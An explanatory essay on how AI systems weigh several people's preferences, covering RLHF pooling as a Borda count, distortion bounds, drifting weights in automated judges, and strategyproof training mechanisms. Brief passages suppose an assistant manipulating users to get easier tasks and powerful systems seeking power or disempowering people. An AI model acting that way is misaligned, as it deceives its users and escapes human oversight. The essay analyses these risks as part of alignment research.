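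*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports Elliott Thornley's reply that the system can avoid the trap by refusing any offer worse than something it previously turned down. After giving up Z, it would refuse the inferior version of Z. Sami Petersen developed this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such exploitation. So a system doesn't need complete preferences to avoid certain losses, but it does need to remember which options it has given up. Two systems with identical preferences and options could then behave differently because of their histories.

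Philosophers have given similar replies about individual people. John Broome suggests that someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also chosen it over worse musical careers, and should stick to that decision unless they repudiate it. People who change their minds may end up worse off, but Broome denies that this always makes them irrational. This is less reassuring for a shared AI system, because its principals bear the loss when it reverses a decision.

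Gaps in a system's ranking of outcomes may even make it safer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers an assistant that adds up its rewards for completing tasks across all the contexts it works in. This assistant has an incentive to manipulate users into giving it easier tasks. If it could rank outcomes within a task but not across tasks, it would have no reason to prefer the easier ones. However, it is still unclear how to build such gaps into a system on a large scale.

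### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley argues that high-stakes systems should not have complete objectives, drawing on impossibility theorems about decisions that affect how many people exist. One theorem, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a group of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living seems no worse. If enough people have been added, giving everyone the same very low level of well-being may seem no worse either. Raising everyone a little above that level is clearly an improvement. By these steps, a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the original group. But most people think that some group of very happy people is as good as any such population.

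No complete and consistent ranking can respect all four judgments. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open and proves that at least two in the cycle must be, because if only one were open, the others would determine it.

Another approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one of them is therefore 25 per cent or more. In a cycle of n steps, at least one is 1/n or more.

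A system that assigns probabilities to the possible weights can choose the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. If every weight for Ana from 0.3 to 0.5 is equally likely, Z has a 62.5 per cent chance of being best and Y has 37.5 per cent. A system that required a lead of 20 percentage points would choose Z, while one that required 30 would ask for supervision. But if the system maximised the expected score, its uncertainty would not affect its choice, because it would act as though Ana's weight were 0.4, the average of the range.

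Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. Eckersley doesn't prove this, but draws an analogy to totalitarian movements, which often claimed moral certainty. A system that was uncertain about what was best might also seek power to keep its options open. The theorems support leaving some comparisons undecided more strongly than the conjectures support the claim that doing so would make a system safe.

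### Norms in place of aggregate preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and rejects aggregate preferences as the goal. One reason is that the preferences developers collect are often not about welfare. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Their answers don't show whether the chatbot should do so once we consider the copyright holders. Giving those holders a veto might be fairer than counting everyone equally. Similarly, if most people who label harmful text don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their labels will make the system overlook it.

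The other main objection is political. Companies that could build a system to maximise the total satisfaction of humanity's preferences must satisfy investors and governments, so they have little incentive to make it impartial. Even trying to build one would concentrate enormous power and would probably impose its creators' values on everyone else. Calculating the best plan for everybody would also be practically impossible.

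The proposed alternative is contractualist, meaning that its standards come from what the affected parties could agree to. Each system would follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant would help its user without harming others, and wouldn't pretend to know the right answer when the user faced a hard choice. People might find it easier to agree on such norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's welfare. Where they couldn't agree, they could use separate systems, as long as these didn't seriously harm anyone else.

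This argument is convincing against one system that maximises preferences for all of humanity, but less convincing as a way to avoid weights in smaller shared systems. Ana, Ben and Chloe can't use separate systems if they share one budget, and they would still have to agree on a norm. Their agreement could depend on who would lose least by walking away. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recognises this problem and suggests requiring a fair starting point or terms that nobody could reasonably reject, but it doesn't specify what either would require.

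Norms can still settle some cases without anyone choosing weights. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that a shared system should never leave a member with nothing. That rules out X, which gives Ben and Chloe nothing, and Y, which gives Ana nothing, so the system chooses Z.

### Whether consistent choices imply weights

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that the norm only hides the weights. By choosing Z, the system acts as though Ana's weight were between 0.375 and 0.583. Further choices would narrow that range, and enough of them might give a nearly exact figure. If every consistent system has weights anyway, it seems better to choose them openly.

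Harsanyi's theorem supports this reply when the system can rank every lottery, follows the other expected utility axioms and respects unanimous preferences. If a system drops one of these conditions, there may be no fixed weights to find. A system that follows the norm against leaving anyone with nothing would choose Alice and Bob's compromise, which no weighted sum selects. But it would also refuse to toss a coin between their favourites, even if both wanted it to.

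A system that keeps the status quo shows this even more clearly. It won't switch from Z to Y, which on fixed weights would mean Ana's weight is at least 0.375. It also won't switch from Y to a version of Z that is better for everyone by 0.02, which would mean her weight is at most 0.35. Both choices are consistent with a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.5, but not with any single weight.

Defenders can still cite Danan and colleagues' theorem, because even an incomplete ranking corresponds to a set of weighted sums if it respects unanimous preferences. The designer must therefore justify a range instead of a single number, and also a rule for acting within that range. Ana can get 0 or 0.5 under the same range depending on the rule, so she could not predict from the published range alone how the system would treat her.

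## Weights that training and automated judges apply without stating them

Ana can at least dispute a published range of weights. Chatbot developers state whose instructions come first when instructions conflict, but she can't learn from this how much each person's preferences counted in training. Any method that turns many people's judgements into one score has to weight those people somehow. If nobody chooses the weights, they come from details such as who answered the most questions.

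### How RLHF pools people's comparisons

RLHF puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset, which typically records the winning and losing responses but not who chose. The developer then fits the reward model's scores to these records. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. If response A scores 1 point higher than the other, A should win 73 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

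Every recorded comparison counts once, so people's weights depend on how many comparisons they supply. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare X, Y and Z equally often and always choose the option they prefer. Y gets the highest score. If Ana makes three times as many comparisons as each of the others, she supplies 60 per cent of the data and X wins. Z never scores above both X and Y, whatever Ana's share of the data.

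The strength of a preference also acts as a weight, but only because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Suppose the formula describes each person's choices, and someone with 100 points at stake picks the better option 99 per cent of the time. Someone with 10 points at stake would then pick it only 61 per cent of the time. If each person gives the same number of answers, X now beats Y in 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons and gets the highest score. Ana's preference between X and Y is ten times as strong as Ben's, but it moves the pooled percentage only about 4.3 times as far. Pooling can take account of stakes, but it understates large ones, and it would ignore stakes if everyone always chose the option they preferred.

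### Why pooled training behaves like a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted in this way ranks responses by their Borda count if people compare every pair equally often. A response's Borda count is, in effect, its average win rate against the others.

This is because, in the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

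In their example, three groups of people value three options, here called P, Q and R, as follows.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 per cent of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 per cent of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

P has by far the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to Q. But Q gets the highest score because it beats R 90 per cent of the time, while P beats R only 60 per cent of the time. Without R, P would win. R therefore changes the result, just as W, which nobody would choose, did under range normalisation.

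The scores also depend on which pairs people are asked to compare. If people compared P with Q twice as often as they compared either with R, P would get the highest score, even though nobody had changed their answers. A developer who chooses which pairs to show people therefore helps decide whose preferences prevail.

A Borda count uses only each person's ranking of the options, so it can neglect a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but greatly harms students who need the money. Proportional and maximin training both aim to prevent such results.

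Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling produces scores that rank responses by average utility if people's tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. That condition fails when one response matters a great deal to a few people and the alternatives matter little to anyone.

Better fitting could not solve the problem in general. Suppose half of all users prefer a new answer and half prefer the old one. Switching to the new answer might gain the first half 3 points each and lose the others 1 each, or it might gain the first half 1 and lose the others 3. If everyone consistently picks the answer they prefer, the comparisons split evenly in both cases, but the new answer is better on average only in the first case.

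### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large this loss can be when people answer inconsistently, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Like Flanigan and colleagues, they measured it by distortion, which here is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained chatbot delivers.

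Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person answers one question and there are many possible responses, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

If people choose their best option over their worst 99 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose 19 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 81 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost cancel out, so every comparison comes out about even. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but it is barely distinguishable in the pooled data.

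Nash learning (NLHF) matches the limit, so with enough data it always delivers at least 43 per cent of the best achievable average. RLHF's guarantee is weaker. Gölz and colleagues prove that if nothing keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, RLHF's worst-case distortion is above 2.34 and at most the square of the formula, or about 5.5 in this case.

Limiting how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose people compare responses A and B almost entirely with a popular response, C, which the original chatbot almost never gives. Most people like C best and slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority wants only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority's votes can give B slightly more wins than A. Since the limit prevents the chatbot from switching to C, it learns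 to give B, which is worthless to nearly everyone. If the developer can freely choose which pairs of responses people compare, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

These are constructed worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. The example with C also requires comparison data very unlike the chatbot's usual output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when people compare the original chatbot's own responses. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat a high reward score as evidence of high average welfare.

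Knowing something about users can help. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which gives different answers to different groups, matches the 2.34 limit within every group at once. A group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss, if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the chatbot is allowed to give.

### Dividing a limited labelling budget

Human answers are expensive, so a developer may ask people about some comparisons and use a language model to predict the rest. The model will predict some people's choices less accurately than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats how to divide human labels among users as a welfare problem.

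They define each user's utility as 1 minus the average squared error in that user's labels. For example, if the model gives a 70 per cent chance to the response a user really prefers, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. A label from the user reduces the error to 0. The value of one more label is approximately proportional to

expected reduction in error × user's weight × (user's current utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

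The first setting, γ, multiplies the weight of a group that the developer has decided to favour. The second, ρ, works like p in Pardeshi and colleagues' formula, so lower values give more priority to users whose preferences are badly recorded in the data. When ρ is 1, only the weights and the expected reductions matter. When ρ is −5, an equal reduction in error counts about twice as much for a user at 0.78 as for one at 0.94. That is enough to cancel a γ of 2, so a favoured user stops receiving extra labels once the data describe that user much better than they describe other users.

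The program doesn't have the true answers in advance, so it estimates the errors from the predictions of three other language models. It then repeatedly requests the most valuable remaining label. Ding and colleagues tested it on collections of simulated users, with a randomly chosen tenth of the users as the favoured group. The table shows the results for the African collection, where the program could obtain true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons.

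| How the program chose labels | Average utility | Worst-served tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| By value, with γ = 1 and ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| By value, with γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The favoured group gained 4 points with little loss to the average. In the four main collections, doubling its weight while leaving ρ at 1 gave the favoured tenth more than a third of all the labels and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points, but lowered the average and left the worst-served users worse off. Reducing ρ to −5 then gave the worst-served tenth back 1.2 to 1.5 points.

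The researchers also trained chatbots on the resulting data. With γ at 2 and ρ at −5, true labels for a fifth of the comparisons gave 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement from true labels for all of them. The best rival method gave 50 to 59 per cent.

However, changing γ and ρ had little effect on the trained chatbots. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues tested this, no measure of how well the chatbot predicted its training users' preferences varied by more than 0.13 percentage points across four settings, while the gain over choosing labels at random was at least 0.37 points. Finding the model's mistakes therefore mattered more than deciding whom to favour. Each user contributed the same number of comparisons to training under every setting, so the weights affected how accurately the data described people. Experiments with real users could give different results, because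 real users differ in ways that a simulated profile may omit.

### Automated judges whose weights drift

A language model that scores a response meant for several people also gives each person a weight, and Zheng and colleagues measured how unstable those weights are. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight travellers, and made 55 versions of each plan, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the itinerary or how well it met each traveller's needs. A consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score.

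In a test of three automated judges, changing only the order in which a plan for one weekend trip discussed the three travellers moved Gemini-3-Flash's score by up to 2 points, from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five such orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers asked Gemini to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. They then calculated how far changes in the weights alone moved the total:

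shift = sum of (weight in this version − average weight) × satisfaction

The table gives the shifts as percentages of the score spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores for different versions of the same plan.

| Travellers | Average shift | Shift that 5 per cent of versions exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% |

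Drifting weights explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the total variance in scores, so most of the inconsistency had other causes. Zheng and colleagues argue that the drift can still distort training that compares several responses and reinforces the better ones, since a small shift can reverse the order of two similar plans. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how often it happens, because the spread in scores comes from versions of one plan, not from plans of different quality.

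Their variance formula separates the sources of inconsistency:

variance of the score = error in judging satisfaction + effect of drifting weights + remainder

The remainder covers interactions between the first two terms and any other noise. If all n weights drift by similar amounts and always add up to 1, the middle term is

n² ÷ (n − 1) × variance of each weight × variance of satisfaction across people

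Suppose a plan satisfies one traveller at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, and each weight typically drifts by 0.05. The score then typically moves by the drift times the gap in satisfaction, 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If both travellers were equally satisfied, the drift would have no effect on the score. Unstable weights therefore cause the largest errors when a plan serves some people much better than others, which is when the weights matter most.

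Under the formula, scores don't necessarily become less consistent as groups grow. Average weights are smaller in larger groups, so the middle term would shrink if each weight varied by a constant percentage of its size. But in the experiment, that percentage roughly doubled, from 5 per cent with two travellers to 11 per cent with eight.

### Fixing the weights before scoring

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DecompR, sets the weights from the travellers' requests before the judge receives any plan. It gives each traveller a difficulty score based on their strict requirements, milder preferences and conflicts with others, and gives larger weights to those harder to satisfy. A separate evaluation then estimates how well the plan serves each traveller.

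In one illustration, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, which produce weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan that satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. The weighted score is lower because the plan does worst for the traveller with the most requirements, who has the largest weight.

The idea that people should get more weight if they would give up more by joining the group instead of travelling alone comes from the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution. DecompR uses difficulty as an easily computed substitute for that sacrifice. This is reasonable for someone who can't walk far, but it could also favour someone with a long list of expensive tastes.

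Fixed weights made scores more stable. When Gemini scored the better plans directly, rewording caused 3.5 times as much variance for eight travellers as for two. When it scored each traveller separately but chose the weights itself, the ratio was 1.58. Fixing the weights lowered it to 1.20 with equal weights and 1.18 with DecompR's, so the choice of fixed weights made almost no difference.

The researchers also used DecompR's scores to train a planning model, which they tested on 650 new tasks. It scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness, up from 6.17 and 48.1 for the original model. A model trained on direct scores improved group utility to 6.50, but its fairness score fell to 46.4. DecompR also checks facts with software tools and evaluates each traveller separately. The researchers didn't train a model with those features and equal weights, so DecompR's gains may have little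 to do with its particular weights.

### How aligned models rank stakeholders

Training can also change whom a model favours when nobody has told it whom to favour. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave the same eight business decisions to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and to the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions and align with its values. In one decision, a firm had to cut costs. Shareholders wanted aggressive cuts, employees wanted no layoffs, customers wanted the same quality of service, communities wanted to keep local jobs, and a fifth request was to protect sustainability programmes.

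Each version ranked the five stakeholders 50 times for each decision, giving 400 rankings. Park gave 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on, then divided each score by 15 so the weights added up to 1.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
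| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The last row adds up how far each stakeholder's weight is from 0.2. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.4, so both versions had strong preferences. Alignment moved priority from shareholders to customers and employees but hardly made the weights more equal.

The matched comparison is good evidence that Meta's further training caused the change, because the underlying model and the questions were the same, but it can't show which part of that training was responsible. The base model also sometimes gave unusable answers, and Park sampled again to replace them. The weights show only an order of priority, because first place earns 5 points whether the model would give shareholders 21 per cent of the weight or 90 per cent.

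A firm that dislikes these priorities could try to change them with instructions. In a separate experiment, Park gave models 20 choices between a commercially attractive option and one closer to developers' stated values, such as stopping food production when contamination was rising but still legal. Park then added pressure, for example by saying that the company faced bankruptcy. In cases where a model had initially favoured the option closer to those values, the base Llama model switched in 20 of 30, the aligned Llama model in 5 of 57, GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Park concludes that a firm's choice of supplier partly determines which priorities it can set. However, many people would want a model to resist such pressure when food is contaminated, and the experiment did not test whether instructions could change the stakeholder rankings.

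### What an audit can find

The simplest audit counts how many comparisons each group supplied and records which questions its members answered. This can reveal that a group is missing, but it measures influence poorly. If everyone answered consistently, Ana's share of the comparisons could rise from 10 to 49 per cent without changing the winner.

An auditor can detect disagreement among people even if the records don't identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The responses themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when every label judged helpfulness, and 77 per cent when every label judged harmlessness. When the data mixed the two standards, the figure fell to 53 per cent. A drop like this suggests that one score is covering conflicting views, but it doesn't show who holds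 them or how much each view counted.

Rewording tests like Zheng and colleagues' can be used before anyone agrees on the right weights, because a judge that rates two versions of the same plan very differently is at fault whatever the weights should be. However, a judge that ignored Chloe every time would still pass these tests.

Recovering the weights themselves is much harder. A choice of Z implies that Ana's weight is between 0.375 and 0.583 on the 0-to-1 scale, but between about 0.06 and 0.12 on the original points. The auditor therefore has to choose a scale before reporting any weight. To separate Ben's weight from Chloe's, the auditor would also need cases in which the two disagree and independent evidence of what each wants.

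Auditors who study groups face a similar data problem. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate for people of a particular age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender.

A comparison like Park's can show a firm that its model puts customers ahead of shareholders, but the firm still has to decide whether it wants that order. Park recommends that firms measure these priorities regularly and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

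## How principals can misreport to gain influence

Someone who learns how a system weighs people can also change what they tell it to gain influence. The totals for Ana, Ben and Chloe assume honest reports, but each of them could sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Designers can remove the incentive to lie, but usually only by ignoring how strongly people feel or by charging them for influence.

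### Exaggeration and normalisation

On the original points with equal weights, X wins with 100 and Ben gets nothing. If Ben multiplies his whole column by 20, the totals become 100 for X, 210 for Y and 197 for Z, so his favourite, Y, wins. Ana can reply by tripling her own column, which puts X back in front with 300 to Z's 297. Both can keep inflating their points without limit, and the points soon stop measuring how much either of them has at stake.

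Putting every column on the 0-to-1 scale stops this, because multiplying a column no longer has any effect. But people can still lie about the options between their best and worst. With honest reports, the totals are 1 for X, 2 for Y and 1.9 for Z, so Y wins and Ana gets her last choice. If Ben and Chloe each honestly report 1 for Y (their 10 points) and 0.7 for Z, Z's total is 1.4 plus Ana's report, so Z beats Y if she reports more than 0.6. Her true value is 0.5, but by reporting 0.7 she raises Z's total to 2.1 and gets her second choice. Variance normalisation doesn't prevent this either. If she reports 60 points for Z instead of 50, Z wins by 4.80 to 4.77.

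Ben can defeat her by reporting 0 for Z. Even if Ana then reports 1, Z's total is only 1.7. Any report from Ben below 0.3 also works if Chloe stays honest. In general, people who know which two options are in contention do best by giving 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other. If everyone does this, each option's total is just the number of people who accept it, and the information about how strongly they prefer it is lost.

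### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when a rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite.

The theorem leaves open how often such situations arise. Ana's lie about Z helps her only if Z is close behind Y, so she needs to know roughly what the others will report. Ben can multiply his column on the original scale without knowing this, because a larger multiple can never hurt him. Designers should worry most about lies like Ben's, which anyone can tell safely.

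More strategyproof rules are possible if the outcome can depend partly on chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard considered rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that only one person can affect and rules that only choose between two fixed options. For example, a group could draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but everybody might rank both options below a third.

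If a rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below another, only random dictatorships remain. Brandl (2015) notes in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that only one of these treats everyone equally, the one that gives each person the same chance of deciding.

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, that means a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Y, although all three would prefer Z for certain. Gibbard also proved that the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that always avoids such waste is an outright dictatorship. The three could agree to name Z as their favourite, but each would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

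Rules that use people's scores as well as their rankings can do a little better. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) measures how much of the best possible total on the 0-to-1 scale a strategyproof rule can guarantee. With three options and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about half. The best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings guarantees between 62 and 64 per cent, and a rule that also uses the scores of one randomly chosen voter guarantees more than 66 per cent. No strategyproof rule can guarantee 94 per cent. These figures are for the worst case. In the running example, random dictatorship achieves an expected 1.67 out of a possible 2, or 83 per cent. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof and always achieves the best total.

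### Lying in training data

Pooled training can behave like a Borda count, which people can manipulate by ranking a strong rival too low. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, Q beats P, the favourite of 60 per cent of people. If those people falsely claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's average win rate would fall from 65 to 35 per cent and P would win with 60 per cent. This lie would raise average utility from 2.8 to 6, so misreporting doesn't always harm the group. But a majority could use the same trick against a minority with more at stake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists possible defences, including less manipulable voting rules and reward models that represent differences between people.

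Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse training methods that estimate each labeller's preferences separately. They assume that each labeller values a response by the sum of its features, weighted by how much the labeller cares about each. One of their examples has two labellers and two answers with two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Alice cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth.

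If Alice and Bob are both honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system chooses A and Alice gets 0.5. If Alice pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 0.5. The system then chooses B, which gives her 0.75 and Bob nothing. Maximin training is also vulnerable to this lie. If Bob cared equally about detail and warmth, it would make Alice appear to get nothing from A, and the system would switch to B to protect her.

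A single strategic labeller can reduce average welfare from close to its maximum to almost nothing. This can happen when the labeller's preferred answer also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The labeller then claims to value that feature as much as all the other labellers combined value what they want.

Making the training strategyproof can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, ten labellers might each have a different favourite but like a shared second choice almost as much. Choosing one labeller's favourite would satisfy only that person, even though the shared choice would nearly satisfy all ten.

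### Learning from the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by becoming more formal without becoming less detailed. They estimate the weight each labeller gives to each feature from that person's comparisons, then use the median weight for each feature instead of the average. Because the estimates are uncertain, they consider a range of plausible weights for each labeller and choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

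Suppose three labellers give formality weights of −1, 2 and 4. The average is 1.67 and the median is 2, so either method makes the system more formal. If the person at −1 reports −400 instead, the average drops to about −131 and the system becomes less formal, but the median is still 2. That person could move the median only by reporting a number above 2, which would make the system even more formal.

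This method would be strategyproof if it used everyone's exact reported weights. With estimated weights, a labeller's possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behaviour the system might adopt, because a lie could push it towards any of them.

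The bound on welfare loss has two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling their number without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller, which is expensive.

The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. Suppose nine labellers in ten give a weight of −1 to mentioning a student grant, and the tenth, who needs the money, gives it 20. The average is 1.1, so a weighted sum would favour mentioning the grant, but the median is −1, which counts against it. Adding more labellers in the same proportions would not change this. The method approaches the best total welfare only if the median preference approaches the average, which happens when opinions are spread evenly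 around a middle view.

### Describing a model by its impact

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly choose between two options. It describes a model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature the model delivers than choosing by coin toss would.

Suppose a food charity's system must choose between two recipients, one of whom is 3 points needier but 2 points farther away. A model that picks the needier recipient 90 per cent of the time does so 40 percentage points more often than a coin toss would. Its impact is therefore 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on need and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on distance. Compared with the coin toss, this leaves someone who gains 1 for each point of need and loses 1 for each point of distance 0.4 better off, and someone who values need equally but loses 2 for each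 point of distance 0.4 worse off.

Averaging these figures over all the decisions the model will face gives one number for each feature. These numbers and a person's weights are enough to calculate the model's effect on that person's welfare. The possible impacts form a flat-sided shape, like the triangle of lotteries over X, Y and Z, and a weighted sum of people's welfare is highest at one of its corners.

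This description makes it easier to find strategyproof methods. One is to hold a vote on each decision, using people's reports only to determine which of the two options each person prefers. Exaggeration then has no effect, and voting for the worse option can only make that option more likely to win. People also cannot give up a vote on one decision to gain influence over another. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because each decision has only two options, so the method would not let Ana, Ben and Chloe choose among all three of their options at once.

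The vote can follow the majority, or it can give each option a probability equal to its weighted share of the votes. If the weights are the same for every decision, proportional voting has the same expected effect as random dictatorship. The designer must fix the weights before seeing any reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce this effect, or come as close to it as the designer wants, so the designer doesn't need to train a separate model for each person.

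Ordinary RLHF can also have this effect if people always choose the answer they prefer and the chatbot gives each answer as often as people chose it. But when people with weak preferences choose less consistently, they can gain influence by exaggerating. Ben could match Ana's influence by choosing his preferred answer as consistently as she chooses hers, even though his preference is weaker.

### What random dictatorship costs

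Random dictatorship protects against lying by ignoring how much each person has at stake, which can greatly lower the total. In a choice between X and Y on the original points, it picks X one time in three, for an expected total of 46.7. Always choosing X would give 100, and even a coin toss would give 60. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, however the designer sets each person's chance of being picked, some set of preferences makes random dictatorship lose almost all of the possible improvement over coin tosses. This result is harsher than Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's because it counts only the improvement over coin tosses and allows some people to have much more at stake than others.

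To see how large the loss is in practice, they estimated people's preferences from real choices in four areas: which of two patients should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which chatbot response was better, and which group of characters to save in a trolley problem. The food data came from 19 participants in Lee and colleagues' study, and the chatbot data from 2,387 people.

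| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 80% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more often about particular choices, and agreeing about which features are good is not enough to make it small. The food charity's participants mostly agreed about which features were good but weighted them differently, and the loss was larger there than for chatbot responses.

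Random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than RLHF or a weighted sum when people chose consistently. But all three methods left some people in the chatbot data worse off than coin tosses would have. A guaranteed minimum for everyone prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of a few people whose minimum was hard to meet. The minimum works by giving these people more weight, so it could encourage people to overstate how badly a model treats them.

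These calculations assume that a few chosen features capture what people care about. Allowing for more complicated preferences reduced total welfare by at most 4 per cent. The calculations also assume that everyone's recorded choices are honest, which is a more important limitation. They measure how much of the possible improvement random dictatorship loses, but not how much lying it would prevent. A loss of 16 to 42 per cent seems too large unless the designer has good reason to expect widespread manipulation.

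### Paying for influence

Vote budgets discourage exaggeration by making people give up influence over other decisions, while payments make them give up money. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and how much it values each response. The company maximises the total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

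Without payments, a group can gain by lying even if the company normalises the reports. If it values every response, but not equally, it always gains by understating the value of its least favourite. It can also overstate its size, much as someone might open extra accounts.

The remedy is to charge each group for what its participation costs the others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's original points are dollar amounts. Ana's participation changes the choice from Y to X, which costs Ben and Chloe a total of $20, so she pays $20 and is still $80 better off than under Y. Ben pays nothing, because the system would choose X without him. If he exaggerated enough to make Y win, Ana would lose $100 and Chloe would gain $10, so he would have to pay $90 for a result worth $10 to him.

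Sun and colleagues tested such payments with Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. A group could get a model it preferred by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but with payments it did best by reporting honestly in every case tested. Calculating each group's payment exactly requires training another model without that group. Shortcuts that need less computation either weaken the guarantee of honesty or may require the company to pay some groups.

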